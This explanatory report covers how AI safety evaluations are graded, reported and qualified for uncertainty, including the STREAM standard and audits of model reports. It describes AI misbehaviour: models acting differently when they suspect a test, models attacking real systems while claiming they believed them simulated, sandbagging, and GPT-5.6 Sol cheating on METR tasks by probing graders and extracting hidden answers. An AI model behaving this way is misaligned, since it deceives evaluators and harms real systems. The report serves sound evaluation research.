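The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often the model mentions that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues used a language model to scan the transcripts for such remarks, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

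The rate at which a model mentions being tested depends on how testers count conversations that branch. Souly and colleagues used a version of Petri in which the auditor model can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, often because the tested model has become suspicious. Suppose the tested model mentions a test in the first of four branches but not in the other three. The rate is 0% if testers look only at the last branch, 100% if they count a mention in any branch, and 25% if they average over all four. Souly and colleagues calculate all three rates. A report that gives only one should state which, especially if it uses the last branch, because the auditor may have kept going back until the mentions stopped.

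A count of remarks also misses tests that the model recognises without saying so. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found remarks about alignment testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These percentages don't show whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or recognised just as many and mentioned it less often.

Testers can instead ask the model directly. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from their own staff's real coding work, and asked which was the test. When the tests were ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance and the best got 62% right. All the models could identify sabotage scenarios more easily. This method measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, not whether it does so unprompted during a test. The result also depends on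 the comparison transcripts, which came from one institute and one model, Sonnet 4.5.

Souly and colleagues also separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. A model may become suspicious because a tool returns obviously fake results, which testers can fix, or because someone has asked it to do something strange and important. If the same request would make it equally suspicious in real use, the test may still represent real use fairly well.

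Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reports that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate was much higher in some of the scenarios that matter most, such as those in which the model might resist being shut down. Developers should therefore report rates for each type of scenario as well as an average.

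Evidence that a model recognised a test is hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes an attempted jailbreak involving an illegal online marketplace. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words detected an "adversarial safety evaluation context", but the model gave ethical reasons for refusing. It may have recognised the test and still refused for those reasons. Anthropic treats similar evidence about the Mythos 5 incident as only weakly suggestive.

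### Did it change the result?

An awareness rate is of limited use until readers know whether the model did anything differently. Suppose that the invented model refused none of the laboratory questions, but remarked on 25 of them that this looked like a test. It scored 40% on those 25, which is 10 marks, and therefore earned the other 50 marks on the remaining 75 questions:

50 / 75 ≈ 67%

That is above the threshold of 65%, and it might look as if the model had held back whenever it noticed the test. But the questions that aroused suspicion may simply have been harder. To find out, the developer has to change the signs of a test and leave the questions alone. The entry in its report might then read:

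> A language model searched all the answers for remarks about testing, and two people checked what it found. The tested model made such remarks on 25 questions and scored 40% on them, compared with 67% on the rest. When we removed the details it had mentioned and ran those 25 questions again, it made no such remarks and its score rose to 44%. We could read the tested model's full reasoning but did not examine its internal activity.

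The extra mark would bring the total to 61%, so this evidence suggests that suspicion explains little of the gap. The model could still have recognised the second test without mentioning it. The developer can also check for sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on a few good answers and seeing whether its score rises sharply.

Anthropic made a similar comparison after its incidents. It restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the edited transcript suggested that nobody had authorised it.

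These experiments led Anthropic to correct its account of 30 July, which said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A model that writes "this is a simulation" may therefore be rationalising what it is about to do, so counting such remarks does not necessarily measure belief.

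Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% rate could therefore overstate how willing they would be to harm real systems, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies outside the simulation. The difference between the two rates is probably more informative than either rate alone.

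Another approach is to compare tests with real use. In late 2026 OpenAI described a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI says that a model's beliefs about the purpose of the test may help explain the difference. For example, a model might try to get past an obstacle if it thinks the obstacle is part of a puzzle.

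OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for ranking them. But its post gives no rates, sample sizes or model names for the study, so readers know only the direction of the difference, not its size.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, another OpenAI study, tries to make the test resemble real use from the start. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. The paper reports that rates of evaluation awareness were similar to those in production, unlike in traditional tests. It also reports that for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than earlier production data did.

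The production rate is useful to publish alongside any test. If a model suspects a test in 15% of test conversations and 14% of real ones, its suspicion is no reason to distrust the test in particular. The method is limited when the model works with tools, because another language model has to simulate the tools' responses, and an inconsistency can reveal the simulation. Real conversations also rarely include the situations in which a failure would do the most damage.

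### METR's criticism of Anthropic

In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* marks that claim "Uncertain" and at least mostly agrees with Anthropic's other three key claims. Anthropic's report has a section on evaluation awareness and realism, but METR objected that the company relied on artificial scenarios "without an in-depth analysis of evaluation awareness and its effects on behavior".

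METR rated the information behind the claim as sufficient but found fault with the analysis. Anthropic had described its evidence clearly enough for METR to see that a necessary experiment was missing. METR still agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

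METR had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, involved an early version of the same model. It is the kind of gap METR was worried about, though it doesn't show that the released version was hiding anything.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. In its later assessment, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope, but its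 tests now include one.

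## What should a report say about grading and uncertainty?

An auto-grader passed 60% of the invented model's laboratory answers. Auto-graders make mistakes, so the true share of correct answers may be different. The score would probably also have been different on another 100 questions of the same kind. Either difference could be large enough to move the score past the 65% threshold, so readers need enough information to estimate both.

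### Rubrics and answer keys

Anthropic sees a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. Someone has to decide beforehand what the right thing is and record it in an answer key for a multiple-choice test or a rubric for an open-ended one. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists help work out how to sample and score the responses, while subject experts define an appropriate response. Anthropic thinks a flat refusal is rarely the right answer in biology and cybersecurity, so a rubric for those subjects has to separate the help a model may give from the operational details it should withhold.

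Under STREAM, a developer that uses an unmodified public benchmark meets the minimum by naming it and giving its designers' institution. For any other test, the developer must state the qualifications and affiliation of the people who wrote the answer key or rubric. If it built the test with a partner, it must also describe its own role. For full credit, it must say whether anyone checked the grading materials and what it did with ambiguous questions. In the sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, two microbiologists write the rubric, researchers refine it while reviewing graded responses, and two other microbiologists check the result. The developer drops five questions that the experts disagree on.

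Refining a rubric on real answers is useful because models produce correct solutions that the rubric's writers didn't think of. But it also lets developers loosen or tighten the rubric to get the score they want. A report should record whose answers the researchers used to refine the rubric, and whether they froze it before grading the tested model.

A rubric can be so strict that it rejects a correct figure because the model used different units, or so lenient that it accepts guesses. Answer keys also contain mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues quote Justen (2025), who saw scores on several biology benchmarks level off well below 100% and suspected saturation and errors in the data. If 8 of 100 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 92%. Spot checks give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If experts check 30 random entries and find no mistakes, almost 10% of the key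 could still be wrong.

A report should also state the rule for combining scores. Suppose a model gets both steps right in a two-step protocol and four steps right in a ten-step one. Averaging the two protocols' scores gives 70%, but counting all the steps together gives 6 out of 12, or 50%. STREAM requires developers to flag such weighting to get full credit, because a reader trying to repeat the test could easily pick the other rule.

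### Who or what graded the answers

Under STREAM, developers must give these details about their graders:

| Subject | Minimum | Also required for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders: who they are | Specific qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number, recruitment, and any training |
| Human graders: process | Content of the instructions and rubric; whether grading was blind | Graders per answer; how they settled disagreements |
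| Human graders: agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for having none and a description of the disagreements |
| Auto-grader: identity | The base model | Any fine-tuning or other modification |
| Auto-grader: process | Rubric and instructions in brief; how it judged answers | An example prompt; whether it graded answers more than once, and how the developer combined the marks |
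| Auto-grader: validation | Whether the developer compared it with experts, with another auto-grader or with nothing; the experts' number and qualifications | A measure of agreement; whether the comparison covered all answers or some |

Blinding means that graders don't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. Without it, they may mark the model more harshly or more generously than they mark the human experts in the baseline, which would make the comparison unreliable.

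How graders handle disagreements can change a score by several points. In STREAM's sample, three people grade each answer, and their marks differ on 23% of the questions. They discuss each of these questions for 15 minutes and drop the 7% of responses on which they still can't agree. If graders did this with the laboratory questions and passed 56 of the remaining 93 answers, the score would still be 60%. Counting the seven dropped answers would make it 63% if all of them were correct and 56% if none were. A majority vote or a senior expert's ruling avoids dropping answers, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that a vote can suppress legitimate dissent and a ruling gives one person a lot of influence.

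STREAM's minimum for auto-graders is rather loose, because a name such as "Gemini 2.5" can cover more than one model. A report should give the grader's exact version, as it does for the tested model. Repeated grading reduces only random error. The sample auto-grader marks each question five times, and the developer takes the median. But if the grader tends to reject correct answers that use unusual terminology, it will probably do so all five times.

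The validation criterion matters most, but a developer that never compared its auto-grader with anything still earns full credit if it briefly explains why. A fully compliant report may therefore contain no evidence that the grader works. When developers skip the comparison, the usual reason is cost, which is a weak reason for small tests. STREAM's sample graders spend eight minutes on a question, and at that pace one expert could mark 100 laboratory answers in under 14 hours.

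### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two graders can agree on most responses from a safeguard test and still disagree about which ones are unsafe. Suppose each grader reads the same 100 responses and marks 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe, and they agree on 86. If they had assigned marks at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would have marked 81% of responses safe (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% unsafe (0.1 × 0.1).

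Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here it is low because the graders agree on only 3 of the 10 responses that each marked as unsafe. If each had marked half of the responses as unsafe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that STREAM accepts, is similar but also works with more than two graders.

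Li and colleagues, who built the DiagSafe benchmark, had several language models judge the same responses. With a general safety prompt, Hy3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on 80.02% of the responses, but their kappa was 0.559. That kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 55% by chance alone.

Kappa doesn't measure whether the graders are right. With the general prompt, Hy3 and Qwen3.5-9B agreed with each other on 91% of responses, but with human annotators on only 87% and 85%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the human annotators saw a much smaller set of responses, but it suggests the two models make some of the same mistakes.

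Correlations have a similar weakness. STREAM's sample developer validates its auto-grader on 192 of 1,920 responses and reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with three experts. A Spearman correlation measures only how similarly two graders rank the answers. An auto-grader that gave every answer ten points too few would still have a perfect correlation of 1, even though its scores would understate the model's capability.

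### How often auto-graders are wrong

Li and colleagues compared auto-graders with human annotations on 236 responses. Four of the auto-graders were classifiers trained to recognise unsafe content, and their agreement with the annotators ranged from 69% for MD-Judge to 87% for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and its agreement fell from 87% to 81% when the researchers counted this label as safe instead of unsafe.

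The other three were general language models, which the researchers tried with three kinds of instruction:

| Auto-grader | General safety prompt | Description of the harm category | Rubric for the specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 83% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85% | 85% | 90% |

Each rubric lists, on average, four or five harmful things that a response to its prompt might contain, along with exemptions such as objective discussion of a concept. A response counts as unsafe if it contains at least one of the listed things and no exemption applies. Criteria for the individual prompt improved all three graders, while more detail about the category as a whole hardly helped. Hy3, one of the graders, also wrote the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, but the other two improved by five and nine percentage points without that advantage.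 The best result was 95% on 236 responses, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 92% to 97%.

A rubric also records how bad an unsafe answer was. One DiagSafe prompt asks the model to play a charming man who tells women about inhaling gas from cream canisters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the sensations without enough warning, while MiniMax-M3 also explained how to make the gas and where to get it. A grader with only two labels would mark both answers "unsafe".

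The choice of grader can affect results as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which replacing one classifier with another changed the measured attack success rate by nearly 30 percentage points. Two developers with equally robust safeguards could therefore report very different results just because they used different graders.

Auto-graders may also be biased towards answers from their own model family. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), whom McCaslin and colleagues cite, found that auto-graders recognise such answers and give them higher marks. If a developer used a related model as the grader, this bias would make the developer's model look more dangerous in a capability test, but probably safer in a behaviour test, which is more worrying. Li and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of the problem because their main grader, Hy3,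 is not among the 11 models they tested. A developer that wants to grade with its own model could have another company's model regrade a sample of the answers, and publish both scores.

### Correcting a score for grader error

A report that gives the auto-grader's error rates lets readers correct the score. Suppose that the developer has 40 practice answers which microbiologists have already marked, 20 of them correct and 20 wrong. The auto-grader accepts 17 of the correct answers (85%) and 1 of the wrong ones (5%). If T is the true share of correct answers in the test, the auto-grader should pass this share:

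0.85 × T + 0.05 × (1 − T) = 0.60

Solving for T gives:

T = (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) ≈ 0.69

About 69 of 100 answers were correct, but the auto-grader wrongly rejected about ten of those. The developer therefore reported a score below the threshold for a model that is probably above it.

Readers need both error rates for this calculation, because the same overall error rate can produce different scores. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and the auto-grader marks 10 of the 100 wrongly, the reported score could be anything from 50%, if it rejected ten correct answers, to 70%, if it accepted ten wrong ones. A report can get full credit under STREAM for a single measure of agreement, and so meet the criterion while leaving readers unable to correct the score.

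The corrected figure is only as reliable as the grader's validation. The auto-grader accepted 17 of 20 correct answers, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate between about 62% and 97%. If the true rate is 75%, the model's corrected score is 79%, and if it is 95%, the corrected score is 61%. Forty answers are therefore too few to show which side of the threshold the model is on. The practice answers may also be easier to grade than the test answers, so it is better to validate the grader on a random sample of the tested model's responses.

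When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose a model deceives the user in 10 of 1,000 conversations. An auto-grader that catches nine of these, but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest conversations, flags about 59. The published deception rate would be 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%. In such tests, people should read every flagged conversation, and the report should state how many flags they confirmed. They should also read a random sample of the rest to check for deception the grader missed.

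### Sampling error

Even a perfect grader would leave the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions. With one answer to each of 100 unrelated questions, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10

The 95% confidence interval for the score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. If the developer repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate. The threshold of 65% lies inside the interval, so the score does not show that the model's true success rate is below the threshold. With the same score, the developer would need about 370 questions to bring the upper end of the interval down to 65%.

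Grader error adds to this uncertainty. Correcting both ends of the interval using the grader's rates of 85% and 5% gives a range from 57% to 81%, which doesn't yet account for uncertainty in those rates.

STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty, including the confidence level if the measure is an interval. Full credit also requires the number of runs. STREAM lets developers choose their summary statistics, but McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. The mean shows what the model typically does, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. The maximum tends to rise with more runs, so readers need to know the number of runs to interpret it.

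### Repeated runs and related questions

An interval can be too narrow if it treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. The developer of the laboratory test ran each of the 100 questions five times, which gives 500 answers. Treating them all as independent gives an interval of 56% to 64%, which makes the model appear safely below the threshold. Repeated attempts average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of these 100 questions.

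Suppose half the variance comes from differences between questions and half from randomness between attempts at the same question. Then five attempts per question would reduce the margin of error from 9.6 percentage points to 7.4, and no number of attempts would reduce it below about 6.8. The correct interval for five attempts is about 53% to 67%, which includes the threshold.

STREAM's own example seems to cover only part of the uncertainty. Its fictional model has a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. That is almost exactly the interval one gets from the spread between the runs:

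2 × 8.2 / √10 ≈ 5.2

An error bar calculated from repeated runs of the same questions shows how much the average might change if the developer ran those questions again. It does not show how the model would do on other questions about the same subject, which a reader needs to know to judge whether the model can help in a real laboratory. A report can legitimately give either kind of uncertainty, but it should state which one it gives.

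Related questions cause the same problem. Suppose that the 100 laboratory questions are really 20 experiments with five questions about each. A model that misunderstands an experiment will probably get several of its questions wrong. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples. The 100 questions are then worth only about 33 unrelated ones, and with a single attempt at each, the interval widens to between 43% and 77%. A report should say whether its questions share a passage, a scenario or a source, and calculate the interval from the groups if they do.

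Using the same questions for two models makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the previous model scored 52% and the new one 60%, with one answer per question. If the new model succeeded on 14 questions that the old one failed, and failed on 6 that the old one got right, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points. A reader who had only the two scores would have to assume a margin of about 14 points. To let readers calculate the narrower margin, the developer only has to report the numbers 14 and 6.

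Tests of long tasks often have far fewer runs, since each can take hours and cost a lot of money. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version does so in 6 of 10. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. The runs show that both versions can complete the attack, which may be what matters most for safety, but ten runs per version are too few to estimate precisely how often either succeeds. Readers can't see this uncertainty if a report gives "30%" and "60%" without the number of runs.

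With the grader and the sampling error included, an entry for the laboratory questions might read:

> Two microbiologists with doctorates wrote the rubric, and we froze it before the test. Model B, version 2, without fine-tuning, graded each answer three times using the prompt in the appendix, and we used the majority mark. On 40 practice answers, it accepted 17 of 20 correct ones and 1 of 20 wrong ones. The test score is 60%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 67%, from five attempts at each of 100 unrelated questions. Correcting for grader error raises it to about 69%, so this test does not rule out the ability.

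### When the model cheats

All of these calculations assume that the testers know what counts as a success. Deciding this was the main difficulty in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the estimated time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Using its ReAct harness, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

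METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had three ways to treat such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
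|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The first interval excludes both of the other estimates. It accounts for chance under one scoring rule, but not for the possibility that the rule is wrong. Discarding the attempts was not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

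None of the three treatments is obviously correct. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Finding a hidden answer takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

The result also depends on how well the testers detect cheating, because they count any cheating they miss as a success. METR says that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A report should therefore define cheating, explain how the testers looked for it, say how many runs they reclassified, and give the score under each way of counting those runs.

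METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If METR had printed only its standard figure of 11.3 hours, readers would reasonably have assumed that the conclusion came from the time-horizon test.

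## Do published reports contain these details?

Published reports mostly omit these details. The documents researchers have checked usually include a score and the subject of the test, but seldom enough information for a reader to repeat the test or find out who paid for it. However, the researchers' studies measure quite different things, and much of the material they checked dates from 2025 or earlier.

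### Three biology sections scored against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* is the closest look at safety evaluations. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti scored three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard they all helped to write: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed. Some other developers had published no report for their flagship model, or too little about these tests to compare with the standard.

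The level of detail in published reports varied widely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rates the chemical and biological section for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and lists nothing for DeepSeek R1.

For most tests, two of the three scorers independently judged every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the results, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. The scorers were short of time for the Gemini report, so only one scored it before the discussion. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so no developer had been trying to comply with it.

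The table shows how many criteria some of the tests at least partly met. For Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these are the best results for any test in each model's report.

| Report | Test | Criteria that applied | At least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 20 | 11 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 22 | 8 |
| Claude 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks | 23 | 11 |
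| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test; questions on weapons of mass destruction | 19 | 5 |

Reed and colleagues also considered a hypothetical report that matched the best score any test had earned on each criterion. It would meet 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but only 8 fully. Developers could therefore improve a lot just by learning from each other, but they would still fall well short of the standard.

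Each report did something better than the others. Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but left out human experts' scores, which the other two included. Its chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

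The same virology test shows how much the answer format can affect a comparison between models. OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, so a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends asking for all the correct answers. When it tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so it would be harsh to blame OpenAI for not mentioning the difference. But OpenAI could still have warned readers that two identical scores might mean the test was too easy.

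No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The Claude 4 report, for instance, describes a private test of 33 questions on "specific steps of the weaponization pathway" for biological weapons. Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something, or whether a good answer was a short summary or a detailed protocol. Including one redacted question would have made most of this clear.

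Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out example questions because they could reveal something dangerous or end up in training data, and elicitation methods because they may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. These are real concerns, but a single redacted question carries little risk of either kind, and a developer can show its elicitation methods to an outsider who vouches for them. Omitting what would have changed the conclusion is harder to excuse. OpenAI had already set "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark. Anthropic only had to add how the results would combine, for example whether crossing two of five thresholds would have been enough to change the conclusion.

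### Who tested, and on what terms

Staufer and colleagues scored a broader set of 20 documents on evaluating advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. On a scale from 0 to 2, the documents averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it. The averages were far lower for the testers' access and resources (0.35) and for how the developer chose and paid them (0.15).

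Only 7 of the 20 documents gave any information about access and resources, and none gave enough for the top score. Three mentioned selection, payment or conflicts of interest, but mostly for the people who provided human baselines rather than the testers. Twelve described the testers' expertise. None stated what would make its results out of date.

Seven of the documents came from outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. Averaging the published scores separately gives 0.97 for these seven and 0.80 for the 13 documents from developers, so the outside evaluators were somewhat more open overall. But all seven documents scored 0 on selection and payment, which matter most for outside evaluators because readers trust them largely for their independence. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed such omissions to lack of time, or to a belief that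 the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

Disclosure also varied within companies. Google DeepMind's four documents scored between 0.56, for a model card, and 1.44, for a long technical paper. Part of the gap between developers may therefore come from the type of document they publish, and a company whose model card scores badly may have put the details in a paper.

### A hundred thousand scores

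Reuel and colleagues' software covers far more results in much less depth. They applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations (101,843 according to the abstract, 101,955 according to the main text). Most of the results come from ordinary benchmarks, not safety evaluations.

The software checks whether a record contains a few settings that somebody would need to run the test again. For a simple test there are only two, the temperature and the maximum length of a response. For a test of an agent, the record also needs the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. This is a low bar, and almost nothing cleared it:

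| What the software looked for | Share without it |
|---|---|
| All the required settings | 96.5% |
| Maximum response length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agents only) | 100% |
| Limits on the run (agents only) | 100% |

The percentages refer to 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

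These figures depend heavily on what counts as missing. The software collects results from public leaderboards, common testing tools and volunteers. If a developer stated the temperature only in a footnote to its model report, the database may not include it. It is therefore safer to read the 96.5% as the share of collected scores that nobody could reproduce from the database alone. The share of testers who never disclosed their settings anywhere could be much lower. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources, but a platform that used other sources might find fewer.

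The same caution applies to the finding about benchmarks. The median benchmark had about 3 of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching descriptive record for the software to use. The median benchmark had none, so its low score probably reflects gaps in the database as much as what the benchmark's designers wrote. One of the fields that were empty for every benchmark records whether anyone still maintains it. That field exists only in Evaluation Cards and depends on voluntary submissions.

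More worryingly, only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. The software doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In the invented laboratory test, the margin of error for a single score was about ten points, and two careful testers could easily get results that far apart. Readers can't tell whether a difference comes from chance or from method unless reports give the settings and the number of runs.

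Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, since only 0.8% of their results came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

### Academic papers

Academic papers also leave out these details. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a scholarly database for papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Of the papers they could read in full, 18.4% stated when the test took place. Among those about reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on, and only 2.2% of abstracts did.

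The missing dates made the audit less precise. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time, and they had to estimate the date where a paper gave none. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may be more careful and test newer models. Many of the estimated dates may also be too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were. The tested models lagged in either case, but the size of the lag is uncertain.

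Many readers see only the abstract, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis can't tell that the study used a small, cheap model without reasoning or web search.

They also cite a fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 58 to 40 over two releases. This seems to conflict with the impression of Reed and colleagues that model reports have become more detailed over time. Both could be right, because an average can fall while the most careful developers improve, and the index covers transparency in general. But the impression isn't based on measurement, and three reports from one spring couldn't establish a trend.

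### Two reports from late 2026

Two Anthropic documents illustrate what newer reports disclose about test items, elicitation, test conditions and grading. Both come from a single company, and this report does not score them.

The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 clearly states that Anthropic ran the agent safety tests without the additional protections it applies in production, so readers know that the results describe the model rather than the deployed product. In a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training.

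The summary's biological conclusion rests largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had not reached the level at which it could help to create novel weapons, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept that model below the level. The reasoning is easy to follow, but McCaslin and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison because a series of small gains in capability can add up to a large one.

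The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes contain useful details about the biology exercise, which had one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, of whom 13 in the first and 14 in the second said that it would have been impossible to do the task within 16 hours without the model. Readers can see that these are opinions rather than results from a control group, and can discount them accordingly. Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had significant problems with the software and tools around the model. This detail about elicitation is helpful because it means the results may understate what the model could do with a smoother set-up.

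Mowshowitz writes that METR received an early version of the model for testing, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had noted that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version. If the aim is to rule something out, testing a stronger version than the released one is a safer error than testing a weaker one, as long as the report discloses the difference.

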